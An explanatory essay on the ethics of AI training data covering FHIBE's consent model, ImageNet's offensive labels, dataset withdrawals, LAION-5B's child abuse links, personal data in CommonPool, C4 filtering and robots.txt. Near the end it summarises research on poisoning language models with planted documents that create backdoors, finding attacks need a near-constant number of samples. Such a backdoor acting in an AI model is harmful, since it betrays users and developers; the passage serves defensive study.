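By then, developers who wanted to check their software for bias had to either use photographs taken without consent or not check at all. Alice Xiang, Sony's head of AI governance, calls this a catch-22 in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). Her team at Sony AI, the company's research division, spent three years building an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), and described it in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and regions. Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the team compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and found it set a higher standard for diversity and consent.

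*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony recruited people for the dataset. Sony considered ten data vendors, gave six a trial and hired four, which found participants among crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, because all the instructions were in English. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. These four states have some of the strictest American laws on biometric or consumer privacy, which probably explains why Sony excluded their residents even though it asked participants for permission.

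Everyone identifiable in a picture had to sign a consent form. The recruitment messages warned participants that strangers might misuse their public photographs, for instance to make deepfakes. Participants described their own ancestry, pronouns, age and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. Software painted over bystanders, and reviewers checked the results.

Vendors had to pay participants and annotators at least the minimum wage where they lived. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) adds that each vendor had to report its hourly rates in advance and explain how it calculated them and the number of paid hours. If a country had no minimum wage, Sony had to approve the rate.

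FHIBE participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises that within 30 days it will replace their pictures, publish a new version of the dataset and email every registered user to delete the old one. This goes further than CommonPool, whose curators have no list of users to contact, but Sony still relies on users to delete their copies. When FHIBE moved to a platform called Mozilla Data Collective in October 2026, Sony ended all earlier licences and told users to delete every copy they held (*Website Terms of Use*, 2026).

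Sony AI's FHIBE team found diversity harder to obtain than it had expected. In *The FHIBE Team* (2025), researcher Julienne LaChance recalls that vendors met the target for each category separately. Their pictures showed people with many skin tones, but only the white people were swimming or doing yoga. A model tested on such pictures might seem to perform badly on dark skin when it actually performs badly on plain backgrounds, or the reverse.

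*FHIBE*, an essay by the project's leader, reports that models tested on the finished dataset tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though results varied by model and task. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, misjudged people's gender on the basis of their hairstyle. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural settings and crime. An audit that only counted misclassified faces would have missed these last two findings, which concern stereotypes.

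The photographs cost about $308,500 to collect, or about $30 each. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, and neither figure includes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 per photograph, collecting a dataset the size of IBM's million faces with consent would cost $30 million, and one the size of CommonPool would cost about $380 billion. Costs might fall with practice, and Xiang hopes that others will copy the procedure. But developers could not obtain billions of pictures this way, so consent on these terms is realistic only for test sets and for models that can learn from much less data.

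FHIBE doesn't need to be as large as a general training set because Sony allows it to be used only for testing, or for training tools that detect or reduce bias. Developers still train their models on large numbers of images, often scraped without consent, as Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* notes. A company can use FHIBE to learn that its model performs poorly on older women, but it has to get the images to correct this from another source.

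FHIBE contains no children because Sony judged the privacy problems too serious, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a car's cameras detect children less reliably than adults. It over-represents younger adults and people of African or Asian ancestry, and under-represents older people and people with lighter skin tones. Participants may also have submitted pictures of other people that they found online. Sony searched the web for copies but acknowledges that such searches miss some.

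### Better representation and surveillance

A more accurate face recognition system is also a better surveillance tool. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of US police forces which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by officers and subjected to face recognition searches. A group can therefore be rare in the benchmarks but common among the people police search for. Adding its members to the training data should reduce how many of them are wrongly matched to a suspect, but it also makes it easier to track those the system matches correctly, such as people at a protest.

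Whether better representation helps a group depends on who uses the system and for what. It helps someone whose phone doesn't recognize their face. It would also have helped someone the police arrested because of a false match, which is the best reply to critics who would rather leave the gaps alone. But it does nothing for a person who objects to being identified at all, and dataset makers have little control over how their data is used. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* reports that Microsoft intended its MS Celeb dataset, with 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, for academic purposes. Military researchers used it, as did the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii, the maker of Face++. Microsoft withdrew it in 2019, though withdrawn datasets often stay in use.

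IBM went further and told the US Congress in June 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Sony relies on a contract that forbids anyone to use FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or sorting people by biometric traits. The ban makes it harder for a vendor to improve such tools with pictures of people who agreed to help make AI fairer. It also stops an outside auditor from using FHIBE to check whether a police system misidentifies darker-skinned women.

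## ImageNet's categories of people and the limits of withdrawing a dataset

A dataset can wrong people by including them without their agreement, as IBM's face dataset did, or by the way it labels them. The image collection ImageNet once sorted photographs of ordinary people into 2,832 categories, including "kleptomaniac", "snob" and several racial slurs. After about ten years, its makers decided to delete more than half of these categories and advised against using most of the others. Other researchers withdrew whole datasets, but copies stayed in use.

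### How dictionary entries became classes of people

ImageNet appeared in 2009 and grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most researchers use only a subset of 1,000 categories, which the ImageNet team chose for an annual competition. DataComp's organisers also used this subset as a test. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), co-written by some of ImageNet's creators, describes how the team built the full collection.

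The ImageNet team took the categories from WordNet, a database of English begun at Princeton in the 1980s. WordNet groups nouns with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, where a coffee table is a kind of table. Its entries under "person" include insults as well as occupations. The team entered each noun into several image search engines, in several languages. Only about one in ten results matched the noun, so the team paid crowd workers to check the pictures. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a batch of pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. The team kept a picture if enough workers agreed.

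This works well for Burmese cats but less well for people. The team tried to screen out insults by dropping nouns that WordNet's definitions marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but many insults carried no such mark. Workers were given a category, such as "loser", and asked only whether a picture showed one. People tend to answer yes to such questions. Search engines also return pictures for almost any noun, so even a category that can't be judged from a picture was likely to end up with a few approved photographs.

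*Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by Crawford, a scholar of AI, and Paglen, an artist, described how ImageNet's photographs of people were labeled. A child in sunglasses was labeled a "failure, loser", a pregnant woman asleep on a plane a "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel a "kleptomaniac". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. Crawford and Paglen compared this labeling to physiognomy, the discredited belief that people's features reveal their character.

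Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the people categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see how it labeled them. This demonstration does not show that any commercial product insulted its users, and the ImageNet subset used for the competition has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The harm to the people in the photographs is easier to establish, since for a decade anyone could find their pictures online with ImageNet's labels attached.

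The ImageNet team was already trying to delete offensive words and balance skin tones, but Crawford and Paglen concluded that neither step could solve the problem, because deciding what a picture of a person means is always political.

### The repair

Yang and colleagues had started work in autumn 2018, and the images of people went offline in January 2019, months before the essay appeared. Twelve graduate students first marked each category as safe, sensitive or offensive. They were told to choose sensitive or offensive if in doubt. Offensive categories included slurs and profanity. Sensitive categories, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", could hurt someone if misapplied. The team counted both as unsafe and planned to delete them.

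Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The team collected ratings for each category until the latest three fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones, so categories that people disagreed on got more ratings. The team advised developers not to train models on any category that scored below 4.

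| Stage of the repair | Categories of people | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without the unsafe categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without those that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Last, the team looked at who appeared in the 139 remaining categories that had at least 100 images. Crowd workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 100 images from each. On average, workers marked only 6.2 per cent of a category's images as showing someone with dark skin, but the share was 66.4 per cent for "rapper".

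The team decided not to publish these annotations, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress that person. They proposed an online tool that would balance a category by removing pictures of the larger group. If 80 of 100 pictures of programmers showed men and 20 showed women, the tool would return 18 of each. It would leave out a tenth of the smaller group so that users could not conclude that every missing picture showed a man.

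This protects privacy, but the user in this example loses 64 pictures, and balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few to be useful. Without the annotations, researchers also cannot check whether a model makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for face software. In a statement that The Art Newspaper (2019) printed, Crawford and Paglen welcomed the repair as a first step but questioned how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper issues.

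### Traits that do not show in a photograph

Both the critics and the ImageNet team argue that some labels cannot be made accurate because the trait is not visible. If one person in 200 is a kleptomaniac and nothing in a photograph reveals it, about 199 of every 200 people a classifier labels as kleptomaniacs will be labelled wrongly, however it chooses them. Chen and colleagues call this error noise. More images cannot reduce it, and neither can more careful annotators, because they see the same photographs.

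A label of this kind can still be true of a particular picture, such as "philanthropist" for a newspaper photograph of a known philanthropist. But ImageNet's workers had no way to check such labels, and a model trained on them would have no basis for applying them to a photograph of a stranger.

The argument applies fully to "kleptomaniac" and "philanthropist", but less well to "Bahamian", one of Yang and colleagues' examples. Some pictures offer clues, such as traditional Bahamian costume, and a search engine favours those pictures. A model can learn to recognise the costume and do better than chance, but it will miss a Bahamian in jeans and mislabel a tourist wearing the costume.

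"Basketball player" is the easiest of these labels to justify, because playing basketball is visible. But it is accurate about what someone is doing, not who they are, since a player at home looks like anyone else. Yang and colleagues wonder whether "person interacting with a basketball" would be better. Developers can describe much of what they legitimately want in this way. *Towards Fairer Datasets*, the ImageNet team's announcement of the repair, gives the example of identifying swimmers to keep them safe.

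The team's ratings only roughly measure whether a trait is visible. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although daughters share no visible feature beyond being female. Workers could easily picture a daughter, perhaps because they had one. They gave low scores to words they did not know. "Cotter", which means a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

A model's accuracy is no better a guide. Yang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 training images for each. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on categories that scored 4 or more, and 53.0 per cent on the rest. Random guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time, so the model had learned something even about categories that people found hard to picture. It reached 89 per cent for "ancient", a person who lived in ancient times, because the search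 engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, the workers had approved them, and the model had learned what artefacts look like. The test images came from the same searches as the training images, so high accuracy only showed that the model could reproduce the search engines' choices.

### What the repair left untouched

The repair did not change the 1,000 categories that most researchers use. Many pictures of other things in these categories, such as dogs or musical instruments, also show people. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) ran face detection software on this subset and found between 101,000 and 132,000 people, none of whom had agreed to be included. Checking by hand, they found 62 pictures that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or had been taken up women's skirts or covertly on beaches. These were in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt".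 Prabhu and Birhane could easily identify many of the women with a commercial face search engine.

Yang and colleagues left the privacy of people in the pictures outside their paper's scope. The ImageNet team addressed it in 2021 by blurring the faces in the competition subset. According to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, the blurring covered 562,000 people, more than four times as many as Prabhu and Birhane's software had found. Models trained on the blurred pictures were only slightly less accurate, which suggests that the team could have blurred the faces from the start.

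The repair could not fix other organisations' datasets either. The Chinese company Tencent had built a collection of 18 million images using the same WordNet nouns. Prabhu and Birhane found that it still had at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had judged unsafe, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Tiny Images was a collection of 79.3 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers at MIT and New York University gathered them from search engines using WordNet's nouns, as ImageNet did. Unlike ImageNet's makers, they did not have several people agree on each label, so *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) considers the accuracy of many labels unclear.

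Nobody had audited 80 Million Tiny Images until Prabhu and Birhane searched its category list for offensive words. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with one racial slur, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Prabhu and Birhane recommended that the dataset's makers delete the offensive categories, as ImageNet's makers had planned to do.

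The makers went further after the press reported the story in the summer of 2020. Antonio Torralba, one of the three, told The Register that they had not known about the labels and had taken the collection offline to remove them. But in their official statement, reprinted by The Next Web (2020), the makers said the collection would not return. They explained that the pictures were too small for people to recognise much in them, so a manual check could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one. This is a good reason not to promise a clean dataset, but they could still have deleted categories by name. The makers of LAION-5B, a much larger web dataset, later took theirs down and released a cleaned version.

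The statement also asked researchers to stop using Tiny Images and delete their copies. This could have little effect on datasets that others had already made from it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard test sets for image classifiers, consist of pictures from Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 has its own labels, so it did not inherit the slurs, but nobody had asked the people pictured in Tiny Images for permission.

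### Copies that outlived the originals

In 2021, the Princeton researchers Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured how much withdrawing a dataset achieves. Their paper, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined 946 papers that cited three datasets of people, or datasets and models derived from them. Two of the three, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had been offline since April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's face dataset, and DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus that researchers used to develop software for tracking people from one camera to the next. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was still available.

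For the two withdrawn datasets, the team sampled about a fifth of the citing papers, and one member read each paper to see which data it used. The table counts uses in papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals.

| Withdrawn dataset | Original data | Derived datasets | Models trained on it | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | 1 | 72 | 0 | 73 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 11 | 17 | 26 | 54 |

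Scaling that up to all the papers gives about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in one year. Some of these researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawal, since papers take months to appear. But the team did not find every derived dataset, so they probably missed some uses. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers using DukeMTMC data that came out after the dataset's removal, many of them at leading conferences.

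Derived datasets explain most of this. DukeMTMC-ReID, which contains pictures of pedestrians cropped from the original video, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses. Its makers had not withdrawn it, so a researcher could download it without learning that anything was wrong. All of MS-Celeb-1M was still on a file-sharing site for academics.

The original makers had also given people little reason to stop using the data. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections, both of which violated the terms of the university's ethics approval. But the dataset's website simply disappeared. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". Neither asked people to stop using the data. On Reddit, some users who knew about the privacy investigations still asked where they could get a copy.

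Models trained on the data are even harder to withdraw. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, whose licence allowed only non-commercial research. Only three passed on that restriction. One forum user wrote that almost everyone assumes a dataset's licence does not cover models trained on it, because the opposite would be extremely inconvenient. A company can therefore benefit from the faces by using one of these models, without downloading the photographs.

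Derived datasets can also create new risks. The team found 41 datasets and types of model derived from the three originals, and 21 of them made a new application possible. One dataset used images from Labeled Faces in the Wild with masks painted on, to help software recognise people who cover their faces. Others added labels for race, gender or "attractiveness".

### Looking after a dataset once it is public

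Peng and colleagues propose that a dataset's makers, conferences and users should share responsibility for it after its release. Under their proposal, makers who withdraw a dataset should explain why, ask people to stop using it and try to get a notice posted wherever copies remain. They should keep the licence and documentation in a permanent archive. The licence should specify whether it covers trained models and which kinds of derived dataset need permission. Conference organisers should require authors to name their datasets, justify the choice and check that nobody has withdrawn them.

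The counts suggest that a check by conferences would help more than a notice on a dataset's website. A clear notice on DukeMTMC's website would have reached few of its users in 2020, because nearly all of them got the data from somewhere else. Conference reviewers could have caught them, but only if they could tell which data a paper used. Peng and colleagues often struggled to do this themselves. They could not identify the dataset in 42 of 446 cases, and none of the 38 datasets they examined had a permanent identifier like those that journals give to papers. Identifiers would take little effort to add, and the conference check depends on them.

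These proposals would govern published research and people who want to follow its rules, but they would not stop a surveillance company that keeps its training data secret. They would also add to the work of dataset makers, some of whom told the team that their work is already undervalued and that further duties would discourage it. A shared host could do some of this added work. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* suggests this role for a proposed US service that would give academics computing power and data.

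A withdrawal that did remove every copy of a dataset would make it harder to investigate the systems trained on it. Crawford and Paglen point out that such systems are already in use, and that investigators need the original pictures and labels to trace the source of a system's errors. Prabhu and Birhane could audit Tiny Images only because it was public. Peng and colleagues recommend that makers of riskier datasets decide on each request for access individually. If the makers of withdrawn datasets did the same, auditors could still examine the data after the public download closed.

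## LAION-5B: an image dataset scraped from the web at scale

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022, when the companies building image generators were not releasing their training data. Anyone could inspect the list, and in 2023 a Stanford researcher found that it included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version eight months later.

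### How LAION chose the pictures

Web pages often attach a short description, called alt text, to a picture for blind visitors and search engines. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used these descriptions as captions. Their software collected the address and alt text of each picture from Common Crawl's copies of web pages, then downloaded the pictures to examine them. It dropped captions of fewer than five characters and very small image files.

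OpenAI's CLIP then decided which pairs to keep. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, *u*, and a caption into another, *v*. It has learned to make the two lists point in similar directions when the picture and caption belong together. The team measured this with the cosine similarity:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A score of 1 means that CLIP's vectors for the image and its text point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they are largely unrelated. English pairs had to score at least 0.28 and all others at least 0.26. Just under 6 billion of about 50 billion pairs passed. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs that OpenAI never published, so data that outsiders cannot inspect influenced which pairs LAION-5B included.

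Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal pictures but kept pornographic and offensive ones so that researchers could study them. Software scored every picture for sexual content and flagged about 3 per cent, and users could filter by the score. The team called the dataset unfinished and strongly recommended using it only for academic research.

Companies still used LAION-5B. Stability AI, one of its sponsors, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it, and the makers of Midjourney also used it. Google trained the first version of its Imagen generator partly on LAION-400M, an earlier, smaller release. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), Google did not release that version to the public, partly out of concern that LAION's data had made it biased.

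### Who answers for a list of links

Like CommonPool's curators, LAION distributes links to images, not the images themselves. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked to have them removed, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

In their audit of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues describe a long chain of people who handle a picture. Somebody uploads it, a website stores it, Common Crawl archives the page, a curator selects the link, a platform such as Hugging Face distributes the list, and a developer downloads the picture and trains a model. Only the website can take the picture off the web, but everyone in the chain can say that somebody else is responsible. The auditors traced one document with a US social security number to a social media account in its owner's name.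 CommonPool linked to a second copy on another site, so deleting the original post would not have changed the dataset.

Hong and colleagues would therefore place more responsibility on curators. A curator can remove a link once, before thousands of developers download the picture, while the picture's owner would have to find every copy and every model trained on it.

Links also make a dataset unstable. Pictures disappear, so an auditor sees fewer of them than the first developers did. Someone can replace the picture behind a link after the curators have checked it. LAION computed a hash of every picture in early 2023, so users can detect such a change by comparing hashes.

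### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

Developers often assume that the flaws of a web dataset matter less as it grows. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing a sample of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. The free program pysentimiento estimated each caption's probability of being hateful, of targeting particular people and of being aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded one half.

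The failure rate rose from 0.298 to 0.344 per cent, a relative increase of 15 per cent. The paper gives a figure of 12 per cent because it conservatively compares the top of the first estimate's confidence interval with the bottom of the second's. The rates imply about 1.2 million failing captions in the smaller dataset and 8 million in the larger.

The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference, but the increase in dataset size alone may not explain it. LAION had also lowered the minimum similarity for English pairs from 0.3 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that it drew on worse parts of Common Crawl. A bigger dataset collected under the old rule might have had the same failure rate as the smaller one. The result also depends on how one program classifies hate, and the researchers knew of no tests of how it handles different varieties of English.

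LAION's filter for sexual content examined only the pictures, so it could not solve the problem of hateful captions. About 6 per cent of the captions on flagged pictures were probably hateful, compared with 0.24 per cent of the rest. But the filter flagged so few pictures that, by these figures, removing them all would leave more than half of the hateful captions.

Birhane's team examined captions, not the models trained on them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people across that entire dataset, cites a comparison of CLIP-like models. Training on the 2-billion-pair dataset instead of LAION-400M doubled the models' gender skew and significantly increased their race skew. This weakens the case for assuming that more data leads to fairer models.

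### The Stanford study

People who worked with LAION-5B had suspected for some time that it contained illegal images. This was difficult to prove because researchers are not allowed to search for such material. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found a way to prove it without viewing any of the images. Thiel selected entries that were likely to be illegal, beginning with those that LAION had flagged as explicit. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, compared the pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, checked matches.

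Thiel examined about 32 million entries. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. These figures do not give a rate for the whole dataset, because Thiel looked where illegal images were most likely to be. They are also too low, as Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. About 30 per cent of the links checked were already dead, he said, and he guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study had found.

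Thiel blamed LAION's filtering for missing child sexual abuse material. LAION had used a model to compare images with a list of forbidden words, some of which were legal terms that such a model could not match to images. A child protection organisation could have supplied fingerprints to catch every image it had already identified. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material as early as 2021.

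The study concluded that the illegal pictures probably had some influence on what the generators could do, and that repeated copies of the same picture could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. But a thousand pictures among billions may have made little difference. The early versions of Stable Diffusion had also learned from ordinary photographs of children and from legal pornography, and could combine the two. Deleting the illegal links would not have removed that ability, so the decision to train one model on both probably did more harm than the illegal pictures did. Thiel told Hendrix of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real schoolchildren.

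A later version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, was trained on data filtered to exclude explicit images. Many users disliked the change and stayed with version 1.5, which they could still download. Stability AI told The Register that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and that its partner Runway had released version 1.5 against its wishes. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford wanted platforms to stop offering models like version 1.5. Runway removed it from Hugging Face the following year, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but by then thousands of other models were based on it.

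### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, not from Stanford. Security researchers usually warn the maker of a faulty product before going to the press, and an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner. However, Stanford had been reporting the links to child protection organisations, which could get the pictures themselves removed.

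When LAION removed the illegal links from the list, it also deleted tens of millions of other entries so that the illegal ones would be hard to pick out. If it had deleted only the illegal links, anyone could have compared the old version with the new one and produced a list of links to abuse images.

LAION published the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The Canadian Centre, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel had supplied lists of more than 16 million fingerprints, which matched 2,236 links in LAION-5B, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. LAION then made two versions. One leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a very high score for sexual content and suspicious words in the caption. The other leaves out about 176 million entries and excludes most sexual content. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal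 private information about children.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. This is a reasonable reading for material the organisations already knew about, since many of the 2,236 links were probably dead. But the figure can't rule out images that nobody had reported. LAION also used exact fingerprints, which stop matching when someone resizes or otherwise alters a picture.

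The re-release dealt with copies better than the withdrawals of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M had. LAION asked people to stop using the old list, and the makers of derived datasets can compare their data with the new list and delete any entries it no longer includes. Researchers must now give their affiliation to get access. But LAION still cannot make anyone clean an old copy. The new list's licence also allows commercial use, although LAION strongly advises companies against it.

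### Personal data in CommonPool

Checking images against fingerprints of known abuse images does not protect people whose passports or home addresses are in a dataset, because nobody keeps a list of such pictures. CommonPool, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, shows how much of this personal information gets through. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million image-text pairs.

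The auditors estimated that the dataset contains at least 136,000 résumés. Text-recognition software found 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters. The auditors checked these by hand and kept the 805 that were legible and did not look fake. They found a matching person online for 168 of these, usually on LinkedIn. Multiplying by a thousand gives 168,000 for the whole dataset. The figure of 136,000 is the lower end of the confidence interval, which extends to 200,000, and it excludes résumés whose owners the auditors could not confirm.

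Some of the résumés gave home addresses, disabilities or criminal records, and some gave details of other people, such as the applicant's children or referees. The auditors also found a photograph of a child lying unconscious in hospital, captioned with the child's full name and condition. A parent may have agreed to such a picture for a news article, and a jobseeker has good reason to publish a résumé. Most of the résumés whose dates the auditors could trace went online before 2022, at a time when few people could have expected an image generator to be trained on them.

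These people's legal protection depends on where they live. According to the auditors, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data even when it is public. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt much publicly available information, though not everything a crawler can reach. California's law also applies only to businesses, so it may not bind university researchers who compile a dataset, but it would bind a large company that trains a model on that dataset. Legal duties may therefore fall mainly on companies that did not help choose the data.

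### What a word list removed

Stricter filtering could address these problems, but it can also harm the people it leaves out. The best evidence comes from C4, a collection of English web text that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases, included "sex" as well as slurs. Such lists are still a popular way to filter text, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

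In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this step. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, but these tended to be long and held a fifth of the text. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31 per cent belonged to largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In the samples the researchers read, 22 per cent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and some discussed same-sex marriage.

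They also used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The word list removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2 per cent in English associated with white speakers. Part of the difference arises because a word can be a slur from one speaker and friendly from another, and the list filters out both uses.

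African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the pages in the finished dataset. Based on the removal rates, the dialect's share would have been about 0.11 per cent without the word list, so the list explains only some of the shortage. Most of the shortage must have arisen earlier, in what Common Crawl collected or in C4's other filters, unless the model trained on tweets fails to detect the dialect on web pages. Dropping the word list would therefore have kept many useful pages without making the dataset representative.

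Dodge and colleagues advise against word lists and expect models trained on the filtered text to work less well for people whose writing is missing from it. They did not train models to measure this, but their evidence about the data is strong and resembles Hong's earlier finding that filtering by CLIP's caption scores removed words such as "transgender" at higher rates. Any filter, including one for dangerous scientific knowledge, removes some harmless text, so developers need to examine what it removes as well as what it keeps.

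### Websites that refuse crawlers

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask each crawler to stay away from some or all of its pages. The file has no legal force, but the major search engines respect it. Its designers were thinking of search engines and archives, and it has no good way to allow search but forbid AI training.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative studied 14,000 websites that supplied text to C4 and two other large datasets. They used archived copies to track changes in each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted if the site completely barred at least one of several crawlers run by AI companies, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

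In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text in the three datasets came from such sites, and by April 2024 the share had risen to 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and it reached nearly 45 per cent for the news sites in that group. Terms of service restricted crawling more widely, covering 45 per cent of C4, although most crawlers do not read them.

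Website owners often expressed their wishes inconsistently. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 per cent of the text barred OpenAI, but sites holding only 13.3 per cent barred Anthropic and 4.1 per cent barred Meta. It seems unlikely that so many owners objected to one company and welcomed another. They may have known OpenAI's crawler by name but not the others. A developer that obeys robots.txt can therefore still take text from people who want no AI company to have it.

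If crawlers obey the restrictions, future datasets will contain less news and discussion and more text from shops and organisations. Sites that bar Common Crawl also shut out the academics who depend on it, while rich companies can pay for a licence.

Even full compliance with robots.txt would not amount to consent for the use of pictures and personal data, because the site's owner decides what the file permits and the person in a photograph on an image-hosting site has no say. New restrictions also come too late for CommonPool, whose links date from 2014 to 2022. Hong and colleagues found that the script for downloading it skips images that carry their own opt-out but ignores robots.txt. When they ran the script, 21.4 per cent of the links failed, about a fifth of them because the website refused access.

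### Text planted by an attacker

A dataset that includes almost anything from the web also includes material that people put there to influence models. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the hope that a developer will train on them. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. An attack on the largest dataset needed nearly the same number of planted documents as one on the smallest, even though the largest was about 43 times the size. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Earlier work had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training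 data, which would make large datasets safer.

Adding clean text therefore does not dilute the poison as much as developers had hoped. It also makes the planted documents harder to find, because a random sample of a larger dataset is less likely to contain one. The models were small by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. The experiments also do not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model, or how many planted documents would survive a developer's filters. Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences.

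### The case for open datasets

Outsiders found the faults in LAION-5B, CommonPool and C4 because they could get the data. Recreating C4 with Google's scripts cost thousands of dollars, so the dataset was public only in principle until Dodge and colleagues put a copy online. Thiel told Hendrix that the Stanford study was possible only because LAION had been open about its data, and that the developers of closed models should also make their data available for audits.

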